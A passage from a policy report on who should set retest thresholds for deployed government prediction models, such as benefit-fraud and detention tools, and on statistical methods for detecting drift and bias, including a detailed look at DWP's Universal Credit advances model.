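Analysts in different offices can apply a technical convention in the same way, and it doesn't change when a new minister arrives. One such convention is the 5% significance level, which allows a false alarm in one out of twenty tests of a sound model. Douglas doesn't deny that such conventions have worked reasonably well, although she cites Carl Cranor's argument that in regulating toxic substances they miss too many real hazards. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels, which had become established without any rigorous justification. A convention can still be useful without one, as with the choice of which side of the road to drive on.

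It is also reasonable to fear political interference. A minister who has promised savings from a fraud model won't welcome a retest that might show it is faulty, and could quietly raise the threshold. Recent American experience lends this fear some support. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, compare M-25-21 with the 2024 memo it replaced. Most of the procedures survived the change of president, including the duty to stop using systems that don't comply. But the new memo dropped some of the protections closest to contested values, including the duty to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision and the requirement to let people opt out. It also dropped the words "equity" and "bias". Friedler worked on the earlier memo, so she isn't a neutral observer, but anyone can check the deletions.

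A conventional threshold resists pressure mainly because people set it before they know the result. An agency can give the same protection to a threshold chosen by weighing its consequences if it publishes the threshold in advance and requires a new signed decision to change it. Using the same threshold across cases is also only desirable when the cases are similar, and wrongly jailing someone does far more harm than wasting an employee's afternoon.

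A uniform technical rule can contain a lot of judgement. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) presents a protocol from the AI lab of the bank Santander for deciding which jobs to automate. The protocol first checks that automation would pay, then scores each job on four risks. A job can be fully automated only if every score is below 0.70 and their weighted average is below 0.60. The researchers set the weights by consensus within the lab, and they acknowledge that the weights "encode a governance choice".

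Suppose a job scores 0.40 for the loss of expert knowledge, 0.60 for resilience, 0.65 for regulatory exposure and 0.69 for damage to trust. With the lab's weights (0.30, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.15), the average is 0.57, so the bank can automate the job. If the weights on knowledge and trust were swapped, the same job would average 0.61 and a human would have to supervise it. The lab deserves credit for publishing its weights, because outsiders could not have worked this out without them.

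A harder objection is that officials may not understand what they sign. A director with no statistical training may sign whatever number the team proposes, and the signature then hides the fact that the team made the choice. The best remedy is to describe the threshold by its consequences. Few directors have a feel for a 2% probability of a fault, but most could understand that each retest costs $400,000, that 49 out of 50 retests at that threshold will find nothing wrong, and that the other one will find a fault that is putting the wrong people in jail. If the director can't explain this trade-off back in plain words, the team should explain it again before anyone signs.

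### What remains technical

El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, distinguish risk assessment from evaluation. Risk assessment identifies possible harms and what an organisation will accept, while evaluation tests whether failures happen and how often. They write mainly about AI agents, but the distinction also applies to a points system like PATTERN. They conclude that ownership of evaluation "cannot sit solely with engineering teams", because the tests come to contain risk thresholds. However, much of the work clearly belongs with those teams.

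| Subject | For technical staff | For the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | How far predictions differ from outcomes, and how uncertain that figure is | Which groups need separate figures |
| Power, the chance that a test detects a fault of a given size | How many cases a test needs | How large a fault may go undetected |
| Costs | The price of a retest; the income people lose | The weight of lost liberty, and whose losses count |
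| Probability of a fault | The estimate and its range | How high it may rise before a retest |

The rat study illustrates the row on power. With only 50 rats at each dose, it could not have detected a chemical that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred. That is a statistical fact, but whether anyone should worry about missing such an effect depends on how the result will be used, and regulators were going to apply this one to millions of people. A bigger study would help, but Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a two-year study of 200 rats, so someone also has to decide whether the extra certainty is worth the money.

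Technical staff should also be able to rule thresholds out. If the monitoring data can't distinguish a 2% chance of a fault from a 3% chance, a threshold of 2.5% is more precise than the data allows, and the team should say so whatever the official prefers.

### Who could decide

The agency that runs a system knows how staff use it and what a retest would disrupt. Friedler and Selbst give this as one reason OMB leaves so much to agencies. By 2024 agencies had reported more than 2,000 uses of AI, from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide, and OMB's single technical office could not oversee them all or know enough about each field. But an agency bears little of the harm from a missed fault, so it has a reason to set the threshold too high. It often judges the results as well, as DWP does when it assesses the fairness of its own advances model. Under M-25-21, officials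 inside the agency sign to accept the risk and can also waive the rules. Courts and voters can hold an agency to account only if they can find out what its threshold was.

Canada requires more senior approval for automated systems as the stakes rise. According to Friedler and Selbst, an assistant deputy minister approves systems at the two lowest impact levels, the head of the department approves those at level III, and the Treasury Board, the counterpart of OMB, approves those at level IV. These approvals cover the use of a system rather than its retest threshold, but the same hierarchy would suit both. Its weakness is that a department's answers about safeguards can lower a system's risk score, so a department might be able to keep a decision in-house by promising more mitigation.

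A vendor should supply evidence and cost estimates, but someone else should set the threshold. The vendor may know the model better than its customer does, and may see a fault first at another customer's site. But it loses sales if a retest goes badly, so it may want too few retests, or too many if it charges for them. It also answers to its customers and shareholders, who usually don't include the people being scored. In *On Predicting Recidivism*, Biddle (2020) argues that people who design recidivism prediction tools make trade-offs that reflect values, and examines *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, an influential court decision on the use of proprietary risk scores in sentencing. If the design is secret, defendants can't easily challenge those trade-offs.

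The buyer also needs a contractual right to run the test. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as it stood in 2024, required departments using proprietary software to keep the government's right to test it when an audit, investigation or court case made this necessary, and to let outside parties review it. A department that signs away this right may be unable to retest a model that crosses the threshold, wherever the threshold is set.

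Independent reviewers can have the expertise without the agency's budget worries, though much depends on who hires them. The paper industry requested the 1990 evaluation of the rat livers, and it led to a looser dioxin rule in Maine. That is a good reason not to let an interested party choose the reviewers, though it doesn't prove bias, because the standard categories for liver abnormalities had changed in the meantime. For the highest-impact systems, the Canadian directive called for at least two qualified experts, or publication of the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal, with a public summary in either case if the full text wasn't open. Reviewers like these are well suited to challenging a threshold in public but less suited to choosing one, since the people affected can't remove them.

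A regulator sees many systems, so it can notice when one agency tolerates ten times as much risk as another. It will probably get more blame for a disaster than for a hundred needless tests, so it should be cautious unless it grows too close to the agencies it oversees. Official bodies have often declined to set the threshold. NIST states that its voluntary AI framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and Friedler and Selbst point out that an organisation with a high tolerance can therefore follow the framework while doing little or nothing. A regulator could reasonably set the highest threshold allowed for a type of system, such as detention tools, and let agencies be stricter.

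The legislature has the clearest authority to decide how much the public should pay to avoid jailing people by mistake. But legislators rarely know much about any particular model, they win few votes by protecting prisoners, and a percentage written into a statute is slow to change. Legislatures do better when they set a testing schedule or name the body that must decide. Congress set a schedule when it required a yearly test of PATTERN. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, it named a body by ordering OMB to write guidance for agencies with public input.

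People who have been through the system know things that the other candidates don't. Ruth could tell a panel what she had to sell while she waited for her advance. They have interests of their own, but a panel can balance these, for instance by including victims of crime as well as former prisoners. Public hearings, the usual way to hear from the public, are much weaker because officials can ignore the objections. Pennsylvania's Commission on Sentencing held one on its proposed risk assessment tool, and *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a paper on judges' resistance to a recidivism tool, cites testimony to the commission. M-25-21 requires even less than a hearing, since agencies need only incorporate public feedback "where appropriate".

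A panel could do more with a narrower job. It could recommend what dollar value to put on the harm, such as whether to count wrongful detention as a loss of $29,000 or $290,000 a person, and publish its reasons. Analysts would then calculate the threshold from that value, so the panel wouldn't have to debate percentages. Members would need pay, training and access to the evidence. They shouldn't be responsible for the threshold itself, because they don't control the budget for the retests.

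None of these candidates combines the right incentives with enough knowledge and accountability, so for serious harms it makes sense to divide the work. For a detention tool, the legislature could set the maximum interval between tests, a panel could advise on the harm, technical staff could produce the estimates, and an independent reviewer could comment on them in public. Because everyone involved could then blame someone else, one person has to sign off on the threshold. That person should work outside the unit that runs the tool and be senior enough to find the money for a retest. An internal search tool does not need this process, and its manager can choose a threshold quickly.

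### The decision record

El Filali and Bedar warn that without traceable evidence, accountability turns into informal judgement and justification after the fact. A written record prevents some of this if the official signs it before monitoring starts. Here is an example for the invented eligibility model.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Use covered | Selecting existing claims for review by staff; no automatic refusals |
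| Threshold | Full retest if the chance of a fault exceeds 5%, if an audit finds wrongly stopped payments for more than 1% of eligible claimants, or after 12 months |
| Reasons | A retest costs $150,000 and would avert 60% of a $5 million harm, of which $4.5 million would fall on claimants |
| Expected errors | At a 5% chance of a fault, 19 out of 20 retests will find nothing |
| Technical choices that could reverse a result | Staff count unclear overpayments as honest mistakes |
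| Dissent | Two panel members put the harm at $10 million because of evictions, which would make the threshold 2.5% |
| Review of the threshold | In 12 months, or sooner if the law, the model or its use changes |
| Signatory | Name, post and date |

The reasons given for a threshold need to include the figures, because a decision-maker could describe any threshold as "proportionate to the risk". They should also include who supplied the value placed on the harm and which harms it leaves out. Anyone who disagrees can then replace one number and see how the result changes.

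Dissent is worth recording even when it doesn't change the decision. In the example, the dissenting members disagree with the majority only about evictions, so the agency knows what to investigate before the next review. If it later finds more evictions than it had assumed, it can lower the threshold without reopening the whole argument. A record that mentions only agreement would also make the threshold look more secure to the signatory than it was.

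The threshold's review date is separate from the date of the model's next retest. A model can pass its retest even though the threshold is out of date, for example because rents have risen and a missed payment now leads to eviction sooner. Holding the review and the retest in the same month is convenient, but the official should settle the threshold before seeing how the model performed.

Canada offers a partial precedent for the signature. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposes that the responsible assistant deputy minister sign a report confirming that a system complies with the directive. Before launch, the department would also have to submit an approved summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent. Signing a threshold record is a bigger commitment, because the signatory accepts a stated chance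 of a stated harm and can't later claim to have approved only the paperwork. When signatories change jobs, their successors should sign the record or replace it within a fixed time, such as 30 days. Nobody should be able to replace the record between an alarm and the retest it triggers.

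## Detecting that the threshold has been crossed

The decision record for the invented eligibility model requires a full retest when the chance of a fault exceeds 5%, but the monitoring team cannot measure that chance directly. It has counts of blank fields, scores, staff decisions and, eventually, outcomes. The team must work out how likely those counts would be if the model were sound, and how likely if it were faulty.

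### What a team can measure at once

| Measurement | Available | A fault it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Same day | A redesigned form leaves a field blank | The same answers now carry a different risk |
| Scores | Same day | Twice as many people exceed the decision cut-off | Errors that leave the spread of scores unchanged |
| Staff overrides | Days | Caseworkers reject far more referrals | Errors that staff don't notice |
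| Appeals | Weeks or months | Complaints cluster in one group | Harm to people who never appeal |
| Outcomes | Months or years | The model predicts more fraud than there is | Anything recent |

Early measurements are good at catching broken data. A jump in the share of blank income fields from 2% to 30% overnight is obvious without a statistical test. But early measurements are much worse at showing whether predictions are still right. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, altered a set of about 590,000 transactions in controlled ways and withheld the fraud outcomes for simulated periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of early measurements detected every change that affected the inputs. It missed the change in which the inputs stayed the same but carried a different risk, as would any method that uses only inputs. Fraudsters have a reason to cause that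 kind of change by making their transactions look ordinary.

Early measures can also give false alarms. Dasari examined the same transactions and found that 190 of 428 inputs had shifted between the earlier and later halves, yet fraud predictions had not consistently got worse. Overrides and appeals are closer to the harm, but their causes are unclear. For example, caseworkers may reject more referrals because the model has deteriorated or because a new manager has told them to.

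### The population stability index

Lenders often summarise a change in inputs or scores with the population stability index (PSI). The team sorts people into bands and compares each band's share at launch, q, with its share now, P:

PSI = sum over all bands of (P − q) × ln(P / q)

Here is an invented example with three risk bands.

| Risk band | At launch | Now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
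| Low | 50% | 30% | −0.20 × ln(0.60) = 0.102 |
| Medium | 30% | 35% | 0.05 × ln(1.17) = 0.008 |
| High | 20% | 35% | 0.15 × ln(1.75) = 0.084 |
| Total | | | 0.194 |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives the customary limits, which it credits to Lewis. A value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial one. By these limits, the change in the example is small, but if courts detain everyone in the high band, they now detain 75% more people. The same limits would apply to a tool that sorts library reminders, because the formula doesn't account for what happens to the people in each band.

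The limits are also the same for every sample size. Suppose a team sorts 100 people into ten bands and compares them with a very large launch population. Even if nothing has changed, chance will push the index above 0.1 about a third of the time. With 10,000 people, chance would rarely push it above 0.002, so an index of 0.05 would be strong evidence of a real change, although a team using the customary limits would dismiss it. The 0.25 limit is no more reliable. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated a shift that put the index at about 0.25, and the index fell below the limit in 27.5% of the samples. If a band is empty in one period but not the other, the index is infinite.

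Solozobov says that a similar industry limit of 0.2 has no theoretical grounding or known error rates. The index is easy to compute and can still give an agency reason to look closer. An agency that wants a trigger linked to harm should first decide which change would matter, such as a rise in the high band's share from 20% to 23%, and then test for that change.

### Choosing error rates by severity

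Suppose that 30% of the cases a fraud model flagged at launch were correct, and the agency wants to know whether the share has fallen to 24%. It needs a one-sided test, since a rise wouldn't be a fault. The number of reviewed cases required is

n = [(a × √(0.30 × 0.70) + b × √(0.24 × 0.76)) / (0.30 − 0.24)]²

where a and b depend on the error rates the agency will accept. For 5% false alarms, a is 1.645, and for 20% missed faults, b is 0.842. These are the distances, in standard deviations, that cut off 5% and 20% of a normal curve. The formula gives about 340 cases.

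Among 340 flagged cases, a sound model would average 102 correct flags and the faulty one about 82. The agency has to set a cutoff between these two numbers.

| Retest if the number correct is | False alarms | Missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| 88 or fewer | About 5% | About 20% |
| 94 or fewer | About 20% | About 5% |

Researchers commonly choose the first rule out of habit. To see when the second is better, suppose there is a 10% chance that the share has fallen to 24%. In 100 such checks, the second rule would on average miss 1.5 fewer faults but cause 13.5 more needless retests, so it is better if a missed fault costs more than nine times as much as a needless retest. With the invented figures used earlier, a missed fault costs 19 times as much for the eligibility model and 49 times as much for the detention tool, after subtracting the cost of the retest itself. For the staff search tool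 the two costs are equal, so the first rule is better.

A check's result also changes the estimated chance of a fault. If that chance was 10% beforehand, it rises to 64% after an alarm under the first rule and about 35% after an alarm under the second. If there is no alarm, it falls to 2.3% under the first rule and 0.7% under the second. The detention tool's revalidation threshold is 2%, so the tool would still be due for a retest after no alarm under the first rule.

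An agency that can't accept either pair of error rates needs more data. About 590 reviewed cases would bring both rates down to 5%.

### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A 5% false-alarm rate applies to one test. If the agency runs the test on fresh cases every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Under the more sensitive rule it is 93%, so the agency would very likely retest a sound model at least once.

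Testing more often makes false alarms more likely. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, studied AI products in which a second AI model, the judge, scores the answers. A common check on the judge compares its recent scores with human scores in a test at the 5% level, and repeats the test whenever a new score arrives. This method raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed. In streams where the judge did change, 16 of the 60 apparent detections came before the change.

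A sequential test avoids the problem by keeping a running total of the evidence. The total can be pictured as the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and bets before each review that the flag will turn out to be wrong. If the flag is correct, the gambler's money is multiplied by 0.24/0.30 = 0.80. If it is wrong, the multiplier is 0.76/0.70 = 1.086. While the true share of correct flags is still 30%, the average multiplier is 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 1.086 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to make a profit. A theorem that Ville published in 1939 then limits the chance that the money ever reaches £20 to at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks.

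If the share has fallen to 24%, the money tends to grow. The agency can set the winning sum according to severity:

| Retest when £1 becomes | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Average cases needed to detect a fall to 24% |
|---|---|---|
| £5 | At most 20% | About 185 |
| £20 | At most 5% | About 340 |
| £100 | At most 1% | About 520 |

These averages assume that the fault is present from the first bet. If the model is sound for the first 340 cases, the £1 will typically have shrunk to about 4p, and the bet must recover that loss before a later fault can trigger an alarm. The usual solution is to start a new bet at regular intervals and retest when any of them reaches its target. This weakens the guarantee, because a false alarm will eventually occur, but the average wait for one has a known minimum, such as 20 months for monthly bets with a £20 target.

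### Sequential tests since 2021

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), Podkopaev and Ramdas applied this kind of test to deployed models. Their method ignores changes that do little damage. Before launch, the team calculates an upper limit on the model's true error rate and adds a tolerance for how much that rate may rise. After launch, the team keeps updating a lower limit on the current error rate. The alarm goes off when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

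For example, if a model got 10% of its test cases wrong, the upper limit might be 12.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the team would need to be confident that the current error rate was above 17.5%. The severity of harm can affect both the tolerance and the permitted chance of a false alarm. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) also has users set a tolerance for deterioration.

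*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster method. It measures how unusual each new prediction error is compared with errors before launch, after reweighting the earlier cases to resemble the people now arriving, so a mild change in the mix of people doesn't raise an alarm. With the chance of a false alarm held to 1%, the test detected a harmful change in medical spending data after an average of 116 cases, compared with 537 for the 2021 method. On bicycle hire data, the figures were 190 and 603. However, the comparison set the older method's tolerance to zero, and WATCH has no equivalent setting. Its alarm indicates that the model no longer fits, which may be true long before the harm exceeds what the agency has decided to accept.

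*Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) distinguishes a change in the base rate from a change in what the scores mean. When interest rates fall, more people pay off their mortgages early, and a model can underpredict the total while still identifying the right loans. Given the number of early repayments each month, Xu's first test checks whether the expected share came from loans with high scores. A second test tracks the total.

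In simulations on American mortgage data that held the link between score and outcome fixed, one regularly retrained model's AUC still showed 70–78% of its actual monthly variation. A monthly AUC chart would therefore have mostly shown changes in the mix and number of loans, plus noise. For a model left unchanged after 2015, a test of the predicted total raised an alarm in January 2018, and a test for any change in the link did so in April. A third test, for whether the link had weakened beyond a set tolerance, never raised an alarm. The model would have needed review if any change in the link mattered, but only a correction to its predicted total if small changes were acceptable.

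Sequential tests can't distinguish a change in the model from a change in the people checking it, such as the stricter reviewer in Zhang and Esposito's interviewing study. Li solves this by giving the current judge a fixed set of old items that already have human scores. Those items never change, so only a change in the judge can move the results. The method caught a real change of judge in all 60 runs, whereas a conventional detector, calibrated to keep false alarms rare, caught it 8% of the time. A benefits office could similarly slip old, settled cases into its reviewers' queue, though reviewers may remember them.

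### Scheduled and triggered retraining

Fixed schedules mostly beat triggers in Dasari's August 2026 comparison, partly because triggers need careful setting. One trigger retrained the model when its recent error rate passed 27%, not far above the normal rate of about 24% before any drift. When retraining was quick, this trigger used an average of 11.7 retrainings before the drift and none after it. With identical settings, it used its whole allowance of retrainings before the drift in two data streams, but saved the whole allowance until after the drift in a third.

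After sudden drift, slowing down the retraining improved this trigger's accuracy from 49% to 72%, because it couldn't fire again while a retraining was in progress. An agency can get the same benefit by requiring a second, independent batch of data before it acts on a marginal alarm. Waiting for that data makes sense for a film recommender, but in a detention system it could keep people in jail.

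Scheduled retraining had its biggest lead over a drift detector on network security data, where accuracy after sudden drift was 88% with the schedule and 62% with the detector, though Dasari tested only three versions of that stream. When the model updated itself after every case, none of 54 comparisons between policies showed a difference of practical importance. Few public agencies could update a model this way, because it requires immediate outcomes and the model in use would never exactly match the one that passed validation. Dasari expects triggers to perform worse when outcomes are delayed.

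### Outcomes that arrive late

When outcomes are delayed, the agency enters what Solozobov calls a blind period, in which it keeps making decisions but can't yet find out whether they were right. A common workaround is to estimate accuracy from the model's own probabilities, which works while the model is well calibrated. When calibration fails, the estimate tends to be too optimistic, so the agency may miss a drop in accuracy.

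A better approach combines a few true outcomes with many predicted ones. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) had one true outcome and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. A second model predicted the missing outcomes, and the true outcomes were used to correct the average error in its predictions. In an image recognition test, the error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for true outcomes alone. The label-free method from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) raised no alarm during the test.

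That modest gain depends on having true outcomes from a representative sample, and the first outcomes to arrive are usually not representative. If someone is arrested two months after release, the agency knows the outcome then, but it can't record a success until the whole follow-up period has passed. In the early months, a team that counted only completed outcomes would find that everyone it counted had reoffended. The team should compare groups released at different times after the same number of months, or estimate the final rate from how earlier groups' outcomes built up.

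### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some outcomes are never observed, a problem known as selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody can observe whether that person would have come to court if released.

Suppose a model predicts that 250 of 1,000 defendants would miss court or be arrested if released. Judges release 800, and 160 of them miss court or are arrested. The true figure for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 160, if none of the 200 detained defendants would have done so, to 360, if all of them would have. The model's prediction could therefore be 56% too high or 31% too low, and more data on released defendants alone wouldn't narrow that range.

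Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high where accuracy matters most. They calculate what can be known without assumptions about the missing outcomes, and give a method for exact estimates when two conditions hold. Released and detained people with the same recorded characteristics must be equally likely to offend, and every kind of person must have some chance of release. The first condition is doubtful in bail decisions, because judges see things in court that are not recorded in any database. If judges become better at spotting risk, offending among released people will fall and the model will appear to have drifted, even though defendants' behaviour has not changed.

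Retraining on selected cases can make a model worse. In a simple example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model accepts only one type of applicant, all of whom succeed. Each retraining on the accepted applicants pushes the model's confidence towards its maximum, because the training data contain no failures.

### Random control samples

The most direct remedy is to choose some cases at random and find out their outcomes, whatever the model predicts. DWP's random control group for advances works this way. Suppose a fraud model gives low scores to 10,000 claims, and staff investigate a random 500 of them and find 10 frauds. Each investigated claim represents 20 claims, so the model missed an estimated 200 frauds. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 100 to 370, but without the sample the agency would have no estimate.

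Random selection also helps the model learn. Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, simulated an insurer that always investigates the claims with the highest predicted risk. Their results suggest that the insurer may never learn the true pattern of fraud, however many claims it investigates. They propose choosing claims at random in proportion to predicted risk, so a claim with a 40% score is 20 times as likely to be chosen as one with a 2% score. This recovered the true pattern in their simulations. The agency has to record each claim's chance of selection to weight the results correctly afterwards.

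Selecting even a small share of cases at random can help. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, a 2022 paper on US tax audits, found that selecting 10% of audits at random could reduce bias in estimates for the whole population by a factor of more than 2.5.

Random checks burden the people investigated, most of whom are honest. An agency can reduce this burden by paying claimants while it checks. Random testing is harder in detention, because a court can't jail people at random to test a model, and releasing people at random exposes others to risk. A court could still learn from the near-random assignment of cases to judges that Dobbie and Yang used. It would see outcomes for some defendants on whom judges disagree, but not for those whom every judge would detain.

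### Small groups

A fault that affects one group can go unnoticed in the overall figures. Suppose a group makes up 10% of flagged cases, and the share of correct flags in that group falls from 30% to 15%. The overall share falls only from 30% to 28.5%. If the agency accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the fault, it would need about 5,700 reviewed cases to detect the fall in the overall share, but only about 50 from the group itself. Li found the same effect in practice. Separate tests for each topic detected a mild fault confined to one topic, but a single test of all the data never did, even with three times as many expensive labels.

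Separate tests can miss smaller faults when a group has few cases. If the group's share fell from 30% to 24%, the agency would need 340 cases from the group to detect the drop. With only 34, a test that kept false alarms to 5% would miss it more than 80% of the time.

Testing many groups also produces more false alarms. With ten groups and a 5% false alarm rate in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Lowering the rate to 0.5% per group brings that chance back to about 5%, but each group then needs about 660 cases instead of 340. An agency that fears severe harm to a small group can accept more false alarms for that group, collect its data over a longer period, or review a larger share of its cases. Reviewing a larger share is usually best because it doesn't delay detection, provided the extra reviews don't delay people's payments.

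### Decisions that alter the outcome

Acting on a prediction can also change whether it comes true. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. Doctors book follow-up appointments for patients with high scores, and some of those patients then stay well.

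Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk of returning to hospital, 80 get an appointment, and an appointment halves the risk. On average, 80 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.40 = 24 will return. A monitor would compare 24 with the predicted 40 and report a serious fault, although the model correctly predicted what would have happened without appointments. Bias can also make a poor prediction look accurate. Feng and colleagues note that hospitals may be more likely to readmit someone the model has already rated high-risk.

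The team therefore has to specify which outcome it is monitoring, such as a patient's risk without an appointment. It can estimate this risk from patients who didn't get an appointment, but only after adjusting for the reasons doctors didn't choose them. Assigning appointments at random removes the need for this adjustment, and is easiest to defend when there are too few appointments for everyone.

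Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose a way to test whether predictions affect outcomes. Before launch, the agency assigns each person one of two predictions at random and compares outcomes between the two groups. If the outcome rates would be 30% and 40%, their formula calls for about 175 people per group. At that size, the expected difference only just reaches statistical significance, so a test would miss it about half the time, and about 350 per group would be safer. For rates of 30% and 31%, the formula gives more than 16,000 per group. The method could suit text reminders for court dates, but no court should give defendants random risk scores at bail hearings.

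### Monthly checks and three-year outcomes

If a tool's outcomes take three years to observe, monthly checks can't show whether its recent predictions were right, even though a tool that can put people in jail seems to need checks at least that often. A fault that misclassified 200 people a month would affect 7,200 before the first of them had a complete outcome, and the agency would then need more time to collect enough outcomes for a reliable test. A more sensitive test can shorten that extra time but not the three years.

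Monthly checks can still catch broken data, and the team can track shorter-term outcomes such as missed appointments. But these are only substitutes for the final outcome, and their relationship to it can also change over time.

The agency also has to allow for faults these checks can't detect. Suppose, as before, that a hidden fault has a 0.5% chance of developing each month. Without evidence from checks, the chance that one exists would reach about 16% after three years. If the monthly checks would catch half of all faults, the chance of an undetected one would still pass the detention tool's 2% threshold in the ninth month, and a full retest would be due even if every check had been clear.

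## Setting triggers for welfare eligibility and benefit fraud systems

A benefits agency can often see the result of a referral much sooner than a prison service can. When DWP's model refers a request for an advance, the employee's decision counts as the outcome, often by the next day. DWP therefore had a year of outcomes when it published a fairness assessment of the model in July 2025. The model was referring some groups far more often than others, sometimes with less success, but DWP had published no rule for how large a gap would require a new test.

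### From online fraud to a live model

DWP used to interview every Universal Credit claimant before paying an advance. After it let people apply online, suspected fraud grew quickly. DWP's data protection assessment for the model quotes the National Audit Office's count of 97,780 suspected cases by the end of 2019. Multiplying that by an average advance of £1,000 or £1,500 gives the often-repeated estimate of £98 million to £147 million.

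DWP introduced the model in 2021 as one of several new controls. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that DWP was analysing the model's fairness every week. DWP also piloted similar models for other parts of Universal Credit, such as self-employment and housing.

DWP declined to publish any results from its trials, saying fraudsters could use the information, according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, eventually obtained an 11-page internal analysis under freedom of information law. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, but DWP saw "no immediate concerns of unfair treatment".

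### The July 2025 figures

For the published assessment, DWP analysed requests made between April 2024 and March 2025. For each group, it calculated the share of requests that the model referred to staff and the share of those referrals that were correct, meaning that an employee refused to pay. DWP then divided each rate by the comparison group's rate to get a relative likelihood. For age, the comparison group was people aged 35 to 44, who made the most requests.

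The model referred people aged 55 to 65 at 2.80 times the comparison rate, but those referrals were correct only 0.58 times as often. It referred non-UK nationals at 2.27 times the rate for UK nationals, and those referrals were correct about as often (0.97 times).

These two results suggest different problems. If one group has more fraud, a model that scores everyone equally well will refer more people from that group, and those referrals will be correct about as often as in other groups. The nationality figures fit that pattern, but the figures for older people don't, so the model probably overrated older people's risk. Honest people in both groups still faced more checks. Because referrals of people aged 55 to 65 were correct less often, wrong referrals per request must have been more than 2.80 times as common as in the comparison group. For non-UK nationals, they were at least 2.27 times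 as common, taking the estimates at face value.

All of this treats an employee's refusal as proof of fraud. If reviewers wrongly refuse the same kinds of people that the model wrongly refers, the model's mistakes enter the records as successes. DWP reduces this risk by not telling reviewers which requests came from the model, but that can't remove the risk entirely.

Relative likelihoods also don't show the underlying rates, and DWP keeps the scale of the model's use secret, but one result puts upper limits on those rates. The model referred people aged 66 and over at 49.24 times the rate for people aged 35 to 44. It can't have referred more than 100% of the older group, so it referred at most about 2% of the younger group (100 / 49.24). For people aged 55 to 65, the limit is about 5.7%. The disparities were large, but the model never referred the great majority of people under 66.

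DWP advises caution about the figure of 49.24 because this age group made up only 0.1% of the data. People this old can get Universal Credit only through a partner or because DWP has moved them from tax credits. Training data drawn from earlier claimants may include very few people like them, which is a good reason to retest a model when a new group joins a benefit.

### The random control sample

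The random sample that DWP mixes in with the model's referrals combines low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". DWP presumably sampled the same fraction of each band, or weighted the results. Fraud was 2.9 times as common among the model's referrals as in this sample, and that ratio could not have exceeded 2 if half the sample had come from each band. For example, if 30% of high-risk requests and no low-risk ones were fraudulent, a half-and-half sample would contain 15% fraud, which is half the high-risk rate.

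If the sample represents all requests, it shows how much fraud the model misses as well as how often its referrals are correct. A model that refers 5% of requests, with a hit rate 2.9 times the average, catches 2.9 × 5% = 14.5% of the fraud that staff would find by reviewing every request. The ceilings for each age group imply that DWP's model referred fewer than 6% of requests overall, so it caught at most about 17% of that fraud. Other controls may have caught some of the rest.

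An agency that tracked only the hit rate could miss fraudsters moving to requests that the model scores as low-risk, because the rate could hold steady. The low-risk part of the sample can reveal this shift, and DWP could probably make more use of it. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), DWP's most senior official, told MPs that the department has no formal random enquiry programme to measure fraud in advances and infers the level from wider statistics. The resulting estimate for 2024/25 ranges from £0 to £60 million.

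### The characteristics DWP could not test

The Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, and DWP could test only age. It asks claimants optional questions about the others, but analyses the answers only if at least 70% of people respond. Too few of those referred by the model did, so DWP has no results for the other eight, including race, sex and disability. It also could not analyse combinations, such as older women. It analysed nationality, reported illness and joint claims by couples instead, but warns that none of these can substitute for a protected characteristic.

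The 70% rule is sensible, because people who skip the questions may differ from those who answer. But a department can collect more answers. It could approach 1,000 referred claimants and 1,000 others after their requests were settled, withhold their replies from fraud staff, and follow up with those who didn't respond. A trigger list should set a deadline for doing this, because a fault that affects only an unmeasured group can't set off a fairness trigger.

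### DWP's reasons and its critics' objections

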